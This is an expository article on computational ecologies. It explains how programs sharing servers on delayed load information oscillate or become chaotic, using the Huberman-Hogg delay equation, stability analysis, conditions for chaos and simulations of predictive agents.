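# Oscillation and chaos when computing agents share resources on delayed information

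## Computational ecologies and the problem of old information

A computational ecology, or computational ecosystem, is a large system of programs that independently choose among shared resources, at different times and using local, delayed and imperfect information. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed the idea from 1988 onwards to describe computer networks without a central scheduler. Under some conditions, the programs spread themselves over the machines nearly as well as an all-knowing planner could spread them. Under others, they crowd onto one machine, overload it and leave, sometimes in a regular rhythm and sometimes with no visible pattern. The question of which will happen also arises for internet traffic, electronic trading and AI agents that share or buy computing power.

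### Two servers and a late report

Suppose that 100 programs send work to two equally fast servers, A and B. A server responds more slowly the more users it has, so every program does best on the emptier one, and the best overall split is 50 each. The programs cannot observe the servers directly and rely on a load report that is always four seconds old. Every second, ten of the programs on the server with the higher reported load switch to the other. At the start, A has had 65 users and B has had 35 for some time.

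With a current report, this rule would work fairly well. Ten programs would leave A in the first second and ten more in the next. Ten would then come back, and A would go back and forth between 45 and 55 users. With the old report, the same rule gives the following results.

| Second | Users on A | Users on B | Users on A in the report | The ten switch to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 65 | B |
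| 2 | 45 | 55 | 65 | B |
| 6 | 5 | 95 | 45 | A |
| 11 | 55 | 45 | 15 | A |
| 15 | 95 | 5 | 55 | B |
| 20 | 45 | 55 | 85 | B |
| 24 | 5 | 95 | 45 | A |

After two seconds, A is already the emptier server, and programs should stop leaving it. But their information still shows A as crowded, so another forty leave over the next four seconds. By the time the reported number on A falls below fifty, only five programs remain there. The programs then move back and overshoot in the other direction, bringing A to 95. The cycle takes eighteen seconds and repeats for as long as the programs keep their rule, even though the rule is sensible.

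Engineers know this behaviour from real systems. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) describes a "herd effect" in which machines that look underused quickly become overloaded, because everyone sends requests to them until new load information arrives. Joining the shortest queue is often the best policy when the queue lengths are current, but Mitzenmacher found in *How Useful is Old Information?* that it can perform extremely badly when they are out of date.

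Mitzenmacher gives two reasons why it is hard to keep load reports fresh. Broadcasting every server's load to every client takes a lot of communication, so systems do it only occasionally. A task also takes time to reach the chosen server, so even a fresh report may be out of date when the task arrives. More communication can reduce the age of information to the minimum the network allows, as *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) points out, but the agents then have to process it all.

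### The vocabulary

Each program in the example is an agent, which repeatedly chooses which resource to use, or what to bid or charge. A resource is anything the agents share, such as a processor, printer, database or communication link. The payoff is what an agent gets from a resource, and it depends on the fraction of agents using that resource. Huberman and Hogg, in a chapter of Nadel and Stein's *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems* (1993), treat payoffs as actual measures of performance, such as the time a task takes or the accuracy of its result. Crowding usually lowers the payoff, but programs that exchange partial results may run faster together on one machine than apart on two, and a program that searches a database may leave behind index links that help the next one. In such cases the payoff rises with use until the crowding outweighs the help.

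Delay is the age of the information an agent uses to decide, which is four seconds in the example. The review rate is how often, on average, an agent reconsiders its choice.

Uncertainty, which is separate from delay, is the spread of the error in an agent's estimate of a payoff. It can be large even when the information is new, because of program bugs, poor rules of thumb or garbled messages. An uncertain agent sometimes picks the worse server, so the population as a whole responds less strongly to a difference in payoffs. If that difference is much smaller than the typical error, nearly half the agents will choose each server. This does no harm when the servers are equal, but it does when one is faster, because growing uncertainty moves the population towards an even split whether or not that is best, as Youssefmir and Huberman show in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*.

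An equilibrium is an allocation that would persist if nothing disturbed it, and it is stable if small disturbances die away. With no delay and no error, Youssefmir and Huberman's agents settle where both resources offer the same payoff, so that no agent gains by moving alone (a Nash equilibrium). In the server example, the even split is an equilibrium but an unstable one. If the programs had been split fifty-fifty for more than four seconds, the report would have given none of them a reason to move. But if one program then strayed to the other server, the report would show a majority there four seconds later, ten programs a second would start to leave, and the swings would begin.

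Oscillation is repeated overshooting of the equilibrium, which may fade or persist as a regular cycle. Chaos is bounded, irregular motion produced by fixed rules without chance. Tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. As the delay lengthens in Huberman and Hogg's model of two resources, the population can go from settling to cycling steadily to moving chaotically.

Irregular movement alone is weak evidence of chaos, however, because chance produces plenty of irregularity in a small population. *Beliefs and Cooperation*, a study of agents that decide whether to cooperate, simulates a group of ten whose behaviour departs from the smooth cycle that the equations predict because the group is so small. The paper stresses the difference between random fluctuation and true instability, which matters for any evidence that comes from a handful of agents.

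The practical damage is thrashing, in which agents switch so often that the system loses capacity to overload, idling and the switching itself. If 100 programs share two servers that can each keep up with 60, none has to wait when they are evenly split. At a split of 95 and 5, one server has 35 more programs than it can handle while the other has room for 55 more, so the pair gets through 65 programs' worth of work instead of 100.

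### Why late correction overshoots

The programs' behavior is a form of negative feedback, in which a departure from the desired state sets off a change in the opposite direction. In an essay on "leverage points", the systems analyst Donella Meadows explains it with a person filling a bath, who watches the water and turns off the tap when the level is right. The gap between the actual and the desired level drives the action, which closes the gap. Her example of the same loop with a delay is a shower in an old London hotel, where the water took at least a minute to respond to the taps and went from hot to cold and back to hot.

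A correction made without delay shrinks to zero along with the error, but a delayed correction is based on an earlier error, so it is still acting when the current error reaches zero and pushes the system past its target. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, simulates a quantity that moves towards a target at a speed of five times the gap, changing only the delay between runs. With no delay, the quantity approaches the target smoothly. With a delay of 0.25 time units, it overshoots a few times and then settles. A slightly longer delay of 0.33 is enough to stop the swings from dying out.

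Meadows adds that a delay is long or short only in relation to how fast things change. In the server example, once A has become the emptier server, programs keep leaving it at ten a second for four seconds, an overshoot of forty. With a report one second old, the overshoot would be ten and A would swing between 35 and 65. Keeping the original delay but letting only five programs switch each second would roughly halve the overshoot. So an hour-old report may be recent enough for agents that reconsider once a week, while a report one second old is very old for agents that reconsider a hundred times a second. Meadows thinks slowing the rate of change is usually the easier remedy, because most delays are hard to shorten.

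### Xerox PARC and the 1988 volume

Control engineers in the 1980s already knew all of this. Huberman and Hogg's group at PARC, the Dynamics of Computation Group, added the idea that networks of computers were becoming systems of this kind without anyone having designed them that way. In a traditional computer, a central scheduler tracks the state of the whole machine and controls when each program runs. Huberman's short article "The Ecology of Computation", in *The Scientist*, contrasts this with "open" systems, in which programs move between workstations, printers and servers and make decisions locally, using information that is imperfect, late and at times inconsistent. Huberman compares these programs to the members of a biological community.

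*The Ecology of Computation*, a book Huberman edited in 1988, set out the programme. Its contributors borrowed from ecology, game theory, economics and evolutionary biology. The theory began with one of its chapters, Huberman and Hogg's *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, which gives an equation for how a population of agents shifts between resources on delayed and imperfect information. They followed it with a simulation study with Jeffrey Kephart in 1989 and a proposal for suppressing the instabilities in 1991. By 1995, in *Distributed Computation as an Economic System*, Huberman and Hogg were presenting the subject to economists as a case where economics might help people design computer systems.

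The 1988 volume also included proposals by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler for markets inside software. *Markets and Computation* describes programs that pay one another for processor time and storage and pass the cost on to those they serve. *Incentive Engineering* (1988) recasts processor scheduling as an auction.

Markets are attractive because a single price sums up the demand for a machine, so programs need to know little about each other. But that price can be out of date. The PARC group went on to build a working market for idle processor time. In the introduction to *Spawn*, their paper on it, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) gave reasons to doubt that what works for people would work for programs. People are "extraordinarily diverse" in their opinions and ways of deciding, which may make human economies steadier than networks of more similar programs. Computers can also make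 decisions orders of magnitude faster than people.

The argument from speed holds only if decisions speed up more than information does. If both sped up equally, the ratio of delay to review time would stay the same and nothing would get worse. But programs can easily end up reviewing their choices far more often than news can cross the network, because a faster processor shortens the time for a decision and does little to shorten the time a message spends in transit. The argument from diversity was a conjecture in that introduction and needs separate evidence.

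Another contrast in Huberman and Hogg's 1993 chapter is that programs are far less sophisticated than people. This described the software of the time, but it fits agents that use a large language model to make decisions much less well. Similarity among these agents may still be a problem, since a great many can run on copies of one model. According to the chapter, designers also have the advantage of being able to write incentives and rules of conduct directly into programs, so economic theory might end up predicting computational markets better than human ones.

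### Delay, similarity and market rules

Oscillation can come from how quickly agents react, how alike they are, or the market's own rules. Writers on the subject often confuse these three causes because each can make a crowd of agents rush back and forth. The causes call for different remedies, and the example of the two servers is enough to show how one might tell them apart.

Delay causes the swings traced above, in the sense that A stays between 45 and 55 if the delay is removed and the hundred identical programs are left unchanged.

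Similarity among the programs can cause oscillation even when the report is current. If all hundred programs review it at the same instant and see 65 on A and 35 on B, they all choose B. At the next review they all choose A. A newer report would not help, although this could be called a delay of one round, since each program commits before it can see what the others are doing. Staggering the reviews would help, and so would a coin toss that kept some of the programs where they were. Similarity also makes the effect of a delay worse. With the four-second report and staggered reviews, if half the programs ignore the report and stay put, evenly divided between A and B, only five programs switch each second. The swings shrink to about half their former width, although the information is just as old.

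Market rules cover how a system sets prices, admits users and pays out rewards. If each server refused a sixty-first user, the number of users on A would stay between 40 and 60, even if the programs were as uniform and the report as late as before. Rules can also do harm. In simulations for the 1993 chapter, Huberman and Hogg let successful types of agent become more common and replace the others. The population settled down when rewards were proportional to performance, but when only the top performers were rewarded, such as those at the 90th percentile or better, the mix of types kept changing and the system never became stable.

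Outside simulations, the three causes rarely occur alone. Trading programs at rival firms may follow similar rules and act on outdated prices, on an exchange whose procedures magnify sudden imbalances. A record of prices from a volatile afternoon will then fit any of the three explanations. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one condition and hold the other two fixed. When such experiments are not possible, the timing of the swings can help. In the example, the cycle lasts eighteen seconds when the report is four seconds old and six seconds when it is one second old, so a cycle whose length changes with the age of the information is a fair sign that delay is contributing.

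## How delay makes a stable allocation oscillate: the Huberman-Hogg model

In the server example, ten programs moved every second towards whichever machine looked emptier. The agents in Huberman and Hogg's 1988 model instead reconsider their choices at random moments and sometimes misjudge a payoff. With these assumptions, we can calculate how old information can be before an allocation starts to oscillate. That limit depends on how often agents review their choices and how sharply they react to a change in reported use. Youssefmir and Huberman restate the model for two resources, and the notation below follows theirs.

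### The equation

Let f be the fraction of agents using resource 1 at time t. The remaining fraction, 1 − f, uses resource 2, and the total number of agents is fixed. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, independently of the others, at an average rate α, so in a very short time Δt a fraction αΔt of the agents reconsiders.

Of the agents that reconsider, a fraction ρ choose resource 1, wherever they were before. Resource 1 gives up αfΔt agents to the review and takes in αρΔt, so its share changes at the rate

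df/dt = −α(f − ρ).

The share moves towards ρ at a speed proportional to the gap between them. If ρ stayed constant, about 63 per cent of the gap would close in a time 1/α, the average interval between one agent's reviews.

What makes the model interesting is that ρ depends on f. Resource 1 pays G₁(f) and resource 2 pays G₂(1 − f), each according to its own use. An agent does not know these payoffs exactly. Its estimate of each one contains an error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it picks the resource with the higher estimate. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is also normal, with mean G₁ − G₂ and standard deviation √2σ. The probability that this difference is positive is

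ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)],

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and comes from adding up the area under a bell curve. When the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half. A lead of σ for resource 1 raises ρ to 0.76, and a lead of 3σ raises it to 0.98.

Delay enters in one place only. Agents compare the payoffs as they were a time τ ago, so ρ takes the old share as its argument:

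df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))].

The first f stays current because the agents that leave a resource are the ones that are there now, whatever the report shows.

Three assumptions are important here. First, the population is large, so the equation can follow the average and ignore chance fluctuations, which shrink as the number of agents grows. Second, the agents review their choices at independent times, so they don't all switch at once, and any oscillation in the equation must come from the delay. Third, the errors are independent across agents. If one garbled report misled everybody in the same direction, the mistakes would not average out, and σ would not soften the population's response as described below. The agents are otherwise identical, with the same payoffs, σ and τ.

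### The critical delay

At an equilibrium share fₑ, the flow into resource 1 equals the flow out, so fₑ = ρ(fₑ). The delay does not appear in this condition because the old and present shares are the same at equilibrium. A longer delay therefore cannot move the equilibrium, but it can affect whether the population returns there after a disturbance.

That depends on the response slope s, which measures how strongly the share of agents choosing a resource falls when its reported use rises. In symbols, s = −ρ′(fₑ), where ρ′ is the derivative of ρ. If s is 3, a rise of one percentage point in the reported use of resource 1 lowers the fraction of reviewing agents that choose it by three points. Differentiating the formula for ρ gives

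s = −(1/√π) · exp(−u²) · (slope of G₁ − G₂)/2σ, with u = (G₁ − G₂)/2σ.

So s is large when crowding changes the payoffs quickly or when the agents' errors are small.

Now let x be a small departure from equilibrium. Replacing ρ by its tangent line turns the equation into

dx/dt = −αx(t) − αs·x(t − τ).

Both terms push x back towards zero, but only the second is delayed. The first is ordinary turnover, because when resource 1 has too many users, more of them than usual come up for review. The second is the reaction to the report. The allocation oscillates when the delayed push is strong enough to overwhelm the immediate one.

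To find out when this happens, try a solution of the form e^(λt). It works if

λ + α + αs·e^(−λτ) = 0,

which is the single-delay case of an equation that Youssefmir and Huberman give for a population with several delays. The equation has infinitely many solutions λ, most of them complex numbers. A disturbance dies away if all of them have negative real parts.

With no delay there is a single solution, λ = −α(1 + s), which is negative. As τ grows from zero, the solutions move continuously, so the equilibrium can become unstable only if one of them first reaches the boundary where its real part is zero. It cannot get there at λ = 0, because the left-hand side would be α(1 + s). It has to arrive as λ = iω, a pure oscillation that neither grows nor fades. Substituting this and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions:

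1 + s·cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = αs·sin(ωτ).

Since the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to one, these combine into ω = α√(s² − 1).

If s is below 1, no real ω satisfies this, so no solution ever reaches the boundary and the equilibrium is stable at any delay. If s is above 1, the first crossing comes when ωτ = arccos(−1/s), at the critical delay

τc = arccos(−1/s) / (α√(s² − 1)).

At longer delays the equilibrium remains unstable, because solutions cross this boundary only in the unstable direction.

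Only the product of the review rate and the delay matters, so doubling the review rate halves the delay that the system can tolerate. At s = 1.1, the system tolerates a delay of almost six average review intervals. The limit falls to 1.2 intervals at s = 2 and 0.17 at s = 10. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* describes a similar pattern in a model where players gradually adjust the probabilities of their moves, and the behaviour depends on the product of the delay and the learning rate.

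The formula also gives the length of the cycle when oscillation begins. Because ωτ lies between π/2 and π, a full cycle takes between two and four delays, close to four when the response is very sharp. The rule in the server example reacted in full to the smallest reported difference, so its slope was effectively infinite and any delay could make it oscillate. Its eighteen-second cycle is four delays of four seconds, plus two seconds that come from moving in one-second steps.

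### A worked example

Youssefmir and Huberman use the payoffs

G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f),

with α = 1, so that the unit of time is one average review interval. The numbers that follow are worked here from these functions.

Resource 2's payoff falls as more agents use it. Resource 1's payoff rises from 4 when it is empty to about 6.3 when two thirds of the agents use it, then falls because of crowding. The difference between the payoffs is G₁ − G₂ = 4f − 5.333f², which is zero at f = 0.75, when three quarters of the agents use resource 1 and both payoffs are 6.25. In this example, that allocation also has the highest average payoff, but equal payoffs do not generally give the best result for the group.

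Agents that make errors cannot maintain this allocation. At f = 0.75 the two resources have equal payoffs, so only half of those reviewing would choose resource 1, too few to keep three quarters of the population there. Its share drops until its payoff advantage is large enough to attract as many agents as it loses. With σ = 0.25 this happens near f = 0.70, where the payoffs are about 6.29 for resource 1 and 6.10 for resource 2. At that point the payoff difference falls by about 3.5 per unit of f. Putting this slope into the formula gives s ≈ 3.4 and a critical delay of about 0.57.

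With σ = 1 the equilibrium moves down to about 0.62 and s is only about 0.7. No delay can then destabilize it.

| Uncertainty σ | Equilibrium share on resource 1 | Average payoff there | Response slope s | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.75 | 6.25 | very large | close to 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 6.23 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.20 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 6.13 | 0.7 | none |

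Noise thus makes the system more stable but the allocation worse. Errors weaken the agents' response to a report, which limits the overshoot, but they also keep some agents on the resource with the lower payoff.

In this example, raising σ from 0 (no errors) to 1 lowers the average payoff by only about 2 per cent, whereas the average falls to 5.67 if every agent uses resource 1 and to 4 if none does. A designer who could not shorten the delay might reasonably accept the noise. The loss would be larger if the best allocation were more lopsided. Here, even the fifty-fifty split that very large errors produce would give an average payoff of 5.83.

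The table also suggests that better measurement can destabilize a system. If reports are one review interval old and σ is 0.5, the critical delay is 1.8, so the population settles. If better measurement then cuts σ to 0.25 but the reports are still as old, the critical delay falls to 0.57 and the population begins to oscillate. For these payoffs, the equilibrium is stable at every delay only if σ is at least about 0.75.

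The stability condition relies on a tangent line, so it covers only small disturbances. For σ = 1, a further calculation shows that the population settles from any starting point and at any delay. Once the influence of the initial shares has faded, ρ stays between about 0.50 and 0.70, so the share eventually stays in that range too. Within that range, the slope of the response is at most 0.98 in magnitude, so each delayed reaction is smaller than the deviation that caused it.

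### From fading swings to a lasting cycle

With σ = 0.25 and a delay of up to about 0.10, the population returns to equilibrium after a shock without overshooting. With a delay between 0.10 and 0.57, it swings back and forth around equilibrium, overshooting by less each time. With σ = 1, these swings appear from a delay of about 0.36 and always fade.

Beyond 0.57, the tangent-line equation predicts swings that grow forever, but the real share must stay between 0 and 1. As the swings widen, the agents' response also stops growing in proportion, because once one resource looks clearly better, nearly every reviewing agent already chooses it, and a larger gap in payoffs can add very few more. The swings therefore settle into a cycle of fixed size. A Hopf bifurcation is the appearance of such a cycle when an equilibrium loses its stability. In this example, the cycle that first appears has a period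 of about 1.9 review intervals, or 3.4 times the delay.

A theorem supports this picture when the response falls steadily with use. Lani-Wayda and Ivanov (2024), in *The strong unstable manifold and periodic solutions in differential delay equations*, start from an unstable equilibrium and construct a two-dimensional surface on which every path spirals outwards to the same regular cycle. Their proof requires essentially only that the equilibrium be unstable, so the cycle exists well beyond the point where oscillations first appear.

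Much longer delays can cause irregular motion. In one of Youssefmir and Huberman's runs with these payoffs and σ = 0.25, nearly all the agents begin with information five time units old, almost nine times the critical delay. The share of agents on resource 1 rises and falls with no evident pattern, and Youssefmir and Huberman describe the system as initially "quite chaotic". Whether chaos occurs depends on the shape of the payoffs as well as the length of the delay.

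### Why chaos needs more than delay

The Huberman-Hogg equation belongs to a well-studied family. Its members have the form

x′(t) = −μx(t) + g(x(t − τ)),

in which a quantity decays at a steady rate while a function g of its own past value replenishes it. The model of two resources is the case where μ = α and g = αρ. The most famous member is a model of blood-cell production that Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published in 1977, in which the body adjusts its output of new cells according to an earlier count. Results about blood cells can therefore carry over to computing agents, provided that their conditions hold.

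Walther (2020), in *The impact on mathematics of the paper Oscillation and chaos*, divides the family according to whether g is monotonic or has a hump. If g only decreases, almost all solutions end up on a two-dimensional set of nested cycles, where motion cannot be chaotic. If g has a suitable hump, chaotic motion is possible.

John Mallet-Paret and George Sell proved the general theorem in 1996. Kiss and Röst (2017), in *Controlling Mackey-Glass chaos*, state that for a single variable, every bounded solution approaches either an equilibrium or a regular cycle if the derivative of g is negative everywhere or positive everywhere. Lani-Wayda and Ivanov use a version that also covers several variables linked in a ring, each influencing its neighbours. Its full conditions are that the functions are smooth, the feedback is strictly monotone, and the delay enters at only one point in the ring.

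In the model of two resources, these conditions mean that:

- σ is greater than zero, because agents that make no errors switch all at once when the payoffs cross, and ρ is then a step and not a smooth curve.
- The payoff difference G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f) falls throughout the range of f, not only near the equilibrium.
- All agents use information of the same fixed age.
- There are only two resources, so that a single number describes the allocation.

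The share f always lies between 0 and 1, so the requirement that solutions be bounded holds automatically.

If both resources only get worse with use, the second condition also holds, because moving an agent from resource 2 to resource 1 lowers the payoff of resource 1 and raises that of resource 2. Two servers that only slow down under load can therefore oscillate forever, with large swings, but in this model they cannot become chaotic, however old the reports are. If a real pair of such servers behaves erratically, the explanation must include something the theorem excludes, such as unequal delays, or something outside the equation, such as chance or changing demand.

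A monotone response leaves little room for chaos, even though the state of a delayed system has infinitely many degrees of freedom. That state is the share of agents at every moment during the last delay, all of which is needed to predict the future share because agents have yet to react to it. Under monotone feedback, the number of times two different solutions cross within one delay, suitably defined, never increases. As a result, if one plots the present share against the share one delay ago, the curves of different solutions do not cross. A curve that stays in a bounded part of the plane and cannot cross itself winds onto a point or a closed loop. If the response has a hump, the number of crossings can increase and the argument fails.

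In the published example, the payoff difference 4f − 5.333f² rises from zero when resource 1 is empty to a maximum at f = 0.375, then falls. Below that point, more reported users make resource 1 more attractive. The hump matters because it is in the difference. A payoff that rises and then falls would be harmless if the other resource's payoff also changed with f so that the difference fell throughout.

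A simplified calculation, again worked here with σ = 0.25, shows the effect of the hump. If the delay is many times the review interval, the population has time to respond almost completely to each old report, so the share of agents on resource 1 in one round is roughly ρ evaluated at the share in the round before. If half the agents start on resource 1, the report makes it look clearly better, and 97 per cent choose it. The next report shows it badly overcrowded, and almost all of them leave. The third report shows resource 1 empty and resource 2 full. Both then have a payoff of 4, so the agents have no reason to prefer either and split evenly, which restarts the sequence.

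A falling response could not produce this cycle of three. Applying a falling function twice gives a rising one, and applying a rising function repeatedly moves a number steadily in one direction towards a resting value. The population therefore settles down when viewed every second round, so from one round to the next it can at most alternate between two values. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous rule of this round-by-round kind has a cycle of three, it also has cycles of every other length and many starting points that never settle into any of them. Here, most starting points still end up on the cycle of three, which is stable.

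This simplified rule is a poor guide to the details of the original equation. Walther reports that Mallet-Paret and Roger Nussbaum found that the two take different routes to chaos, even when the delay is very long compared with the response time. They also found, by his account, that the delay equation has much richer behavior. The calculation makes it plausible that the hump causes the irregularity, but it does not predict when chaos begins.

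A hump does not guarantee chaos either. Kiss and Röst give conditions under which solutions of the Mackey-Glass equation eventually stay on the falling side of the hump, where the theorem of Mallet-Paret and Sell applies again. One of their conditions depends on the delay and is easier to satisfy when the delay is short. The same reasoning works for the two resources. With σ = 0.25, the share eventually remains above 0.375 for every delay up to about 0.75. Swings begin at a delay of 0.57, so between 0.57 and about 0.75 the population keeps oscillating but cannot be chaotic. A steep enough response and a long enough delay are sufficient for oscillation, but in this simple setting chaos also requires swings that reach the rising side of a hump.

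Kiss and Röst also consider cases where keeping the delay short all the time is impossible or impractical. They show that shortening it only in certain states, chiefly when the quantity has fallen to the rising side of the hump, can prevent chaos in the Mackey-Glass equation. For a computer network, this would suggest sending more frequent reports when few agents are using a resource that performs better when shared. This approach may still leave a regular cycle, so it removes the unpredictability but not necessarily the waste.

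The evidence for chaos is mostly numerical. Benedek, Krisztin and Szczelina (2024), in *Stable periodic orbits for delay differential equations with unimodal feedback*, wrote that there was still no rigorous proof of chaos for the usual single-humped functions, including the one in the Mackey-Glass equation, although chaos had been proved for some specially constructed ones. Their results also call for caution in reading plots. When they plotted the present value of certain stable, repeating solutions against the value one delay earlier, they got tangled figures much like those that earlier researchers had taken for chaos. Benedek and Krisztin (2025), in *Connecting orbits for delay differential equations with unimodal feedback*, added that the rigorous results so far explained only relatively simple behaviour, while numerical work pointed to great complexity.

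A jagged graph of the agents' shares is therefore not enough to show that a computational ecology is chaotic, because a long, complicated cycle or a slow approach to one can look the same. A better test is to run the equation twice from almost identical histories and see whether the difference between the runs grows exponentially. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to predict the swings and act ahead of them, but it hardly matters for thrashing, since regular swings can waste as much capacity as irregular swings.

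### What the equation leaves out

Agents in this model move for even the smallest apparent gain, because moving carries no penalty. They therefore keep changing places even at a steady equilibrium. With σ = 0.25 and 70 per cent of the agents on resource 1, an agent there has a 30 per cent chance of leaving when it reviews its choice, and an agent on resource 2 has a 70 per cent chance of switching to resource 1. In one average review interval, a population of 100 makes about 42 moves, half in each direction, so the allocation stays the same. If each move meant copying data or restarting a task, this traffic would be a serious overhead that the payoffs do not include. With σ = 1 the traffic rises slightly, to 47 moves, which is a further drawback of stabilizing a system by noise. A penalty for switching might also make agents ignore small differences and so weaken their response near equilibrium,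 but modeling this would need a different formula for ρ.

The model also has no prices or budgets. Payoffs depend only on use, and an agent's past choices don't limit its next one. In a market, a popular resource would become more expensive, giving agents another reason to leave it. If the price adjusts slowly, it adds a second delay. A budget, by contrast, restricts movement, since an agent that has run out of money cannot follow the others to a resource. How these effects combine depends on the market's rules, so the critical delay derived above does not automatically apply to a market.

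The agents compare two old payoffs without considering that the others have seen the same figures and are about to act on them. An agent that knew the length of the delay could try to estimate present use from past reports, or could choose the opposite of what it expects most others to choose. The equation also treats all agents alike, so it cannot show what happens when some have more recent information or different preferences. Hogg and Huberman studied that question in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), using a model in which successful decision rules gain users and less successful ones lose them.

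In the model, a resource's payoff depends only on its present use. A real server that was overloaded a minute ago may still be working through its queue, so it can be slow even after most of its users have left. Its payoff then depends on past use too, which acts much like an additional delay. The model also holds total demand constant, so it cannot distinguish between an influx of users from another server and an influx of new users.

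Finally, the equation leaves out chance. If 100 agents each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being on resource 1, their share would typically vary by four or five percentage points either way. In a system just below its critical delay, these random changes can keep setting off swings that would otherwise fade. In the simulations in *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information*, for example, the players' strategies usually show only noise at delays where the theory predicts fading oscillations. With few agents, the boundary between a stable and an unstable system is therefore much harder to see than you would expect from the formula for τc.

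## Simulated populations: whether prediction and learning cure the problem

The delay equation describes the average of a very large population, so it can be checked by simulating the agents one by one, as Jeffrey Kephart, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman did in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989). The share of agents on each resource settled, cycled or moved chaotically much as the equation predicted, and the oscillations lowered everyone's payoffs.

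*Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information*, which cites the 1989 study on this point, warns against averaging oscillating runs before comparing them with a theory. Chance shifts the timing of the swings slightly in each run, so after a while one run peaks as another bottoms out. Their average is then nearly flat and looks stable. Each run has to be compared with the theory separately, and only the measure of agreement can be averaged.

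Simulations also show how much stale information hurts performance. In *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) had 20 consumers send tasks to whichever of two servers they believed had the shorter queue. With current reports, a task took 160 time units on average. Reports 50 units old made the times more variable but left the average unchanged, and reports 100 units old raised it to 167. A server works at full speed as long as anyone is waiting, so oscillations cause little delay until a queue runs empty. In a second version, each extra user got a worse place, as in a cinema that fills from the best seats down. Average quality fell from 9.6 to 9.1 at a delay of 50 and to 7.6 at a delay of 100, a loss of about a fifth.

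Kephart and colleagues also studied more than two resources, agents that differ from one another, and agents that benefit when others use the same resource. The equation gives some idea of what to expect in each case. Adding resources does not by itself stabilize a population. If four equal servers share the former capacity of two, each fills up twice as fast, and the response slope s rises by about a fifth. Unequal information can help a great deal. In the example with σ = 0.25, the equilibrium is stable at any delay once about 35 per cent of the agents have current reports, because they offset the late reactions of the rest. In general, the fraction needed is (s − 1)/2s, which never exceeds one half.

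### Stuck on the worse machine

When agents benefit from using the same resource, a population can stay on the worse one without oscillating. Suppose that programs on the same machine exchange partial results. A program's payoff is 2.2 times the share of programs on its machine if it uses machine 1 and 1.8 times that share if it uses machine 2, and σ is 0.5. Each program would get 2.2 if all used machine 1. But when all use machine 2, each gets 1.8, and a program that moves to machine 1 alone gets almost nothing. Only programs that misjudge the payoffs move, and most return at their next review.

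In the equation, the share on machine 1 falls back whenever it starts below about 41 per cent. A small population could still pass that point by chance if enough programs made the same mistake at about the same time. But the expected wait for this becomes roughly forty times longer for every ten programs added, so with a hundred programs the worse arrangement is effectively permanent.

H. A. Ceccatto and Huberman predicted such very long-lived suboptimal states in *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies* (1989), and simulations by Kephart and colleagues confirmed the prediction. Fresher reports don't help, because the old ones are already correct. Larger errors do move the population out of such a state. With σ = 1.2, nearly four fifths of the programs end up on machine 1, but the average payoff is only about 1.4 because the two groups no longer share all their results.

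### Forecasts that everyone acts on

Agents might do better if they estimated what has happened since the last report. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman tried two ways to do this in *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990). "Technical analysts", named after traders who study price charts, projected the present state from recent history. "System analysts" calculated it from a model of how the other agents decide.

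Prediction improved performance when the estimates were good enough. The technical analysts adapted to the system's behavior but could not account for their own effect on it. The system analysts did extremely well when their information about the other agents was very accurate, but could do very badly when it was slightly wrong.

The two-resource example from the previous section shows both weaknesses. If every agent forecasts by adding the change over the preceding delay to the latest reported share, a rise from 60 to 65 per cent gives a forecast of 70. With σ = 0.25, this rule cuts the critical delay from 0.57 review intervals to 0.23. The swings that appear at that point last only about three delays, so projecting the trend in a straight line across a whole delay goes far past the turning point, and the agents react to a peak that never comes. If agents instead measure the trend at the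 moment of the report and project it only 0.1 review intervals ahead, the critical delay rises to about 0.63, slightly better than with no forecast.

The agents now model each other, using reports that are one review interval old. They know the payoffs, but each assumes that the others make no errors and have current information. Unless the reported share is very low, they therefore predict that 75 per cent of agents are now on resource 1, the share at which the two resources' payoffs are equal. This forecast is only five points above the true equilibrium of 70 per cent, but agents that expect equal payoffs split evenly, so the population settles at 50 per cent, with an average payoff of 5.83 instead of 6.23.

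Agents can detect such a mistake because the reports keep showing 50 per cent when the model implies 75. Kephart and colleagues built a hybrid in which agents adjusted their model of the others to fit the system's observed behaviour, and it performed well.

In general, a forecast changes the outcome it predicts if everyone acts on it. Suppose all agents believe the same forecast and have time to respond. If the forecast is slightly above the equilibrium share, the resulting share will be below equilibrium by about s times as much. With a slope of s = 3.4, a forecast two points too high produces a share nearly seven points too low. If the agents then use that share as their next forecast, the error grows again. On the two machines where programs share results, by contrast, a forecast that everyone will use machine 2 keeps them there and so proves correct.

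A forecast influences the outcome less when only a minority of agents use it. Accurate forecasters also steady the population exactly as agents with current reports would, so the 35 per cent figure applies to them too. A system can therefore benefit from prediction even if only some agents predict, provided the forecasters take each other into account.

Klein and colleagues describe another approach, which Hogg used in later work. If use rises and falls regularly, its level one full cycle ago is a good guide to its level now, so agents can look that far back. Under some conditions this brought the population close to the best allocation. It would fail if all agents looked back the same distance, because they would then all be using older information, and a slower cycle would replace the original one. Hogg's agents had a range of look-back times, and the agents that earned more grew as a share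 of the population.

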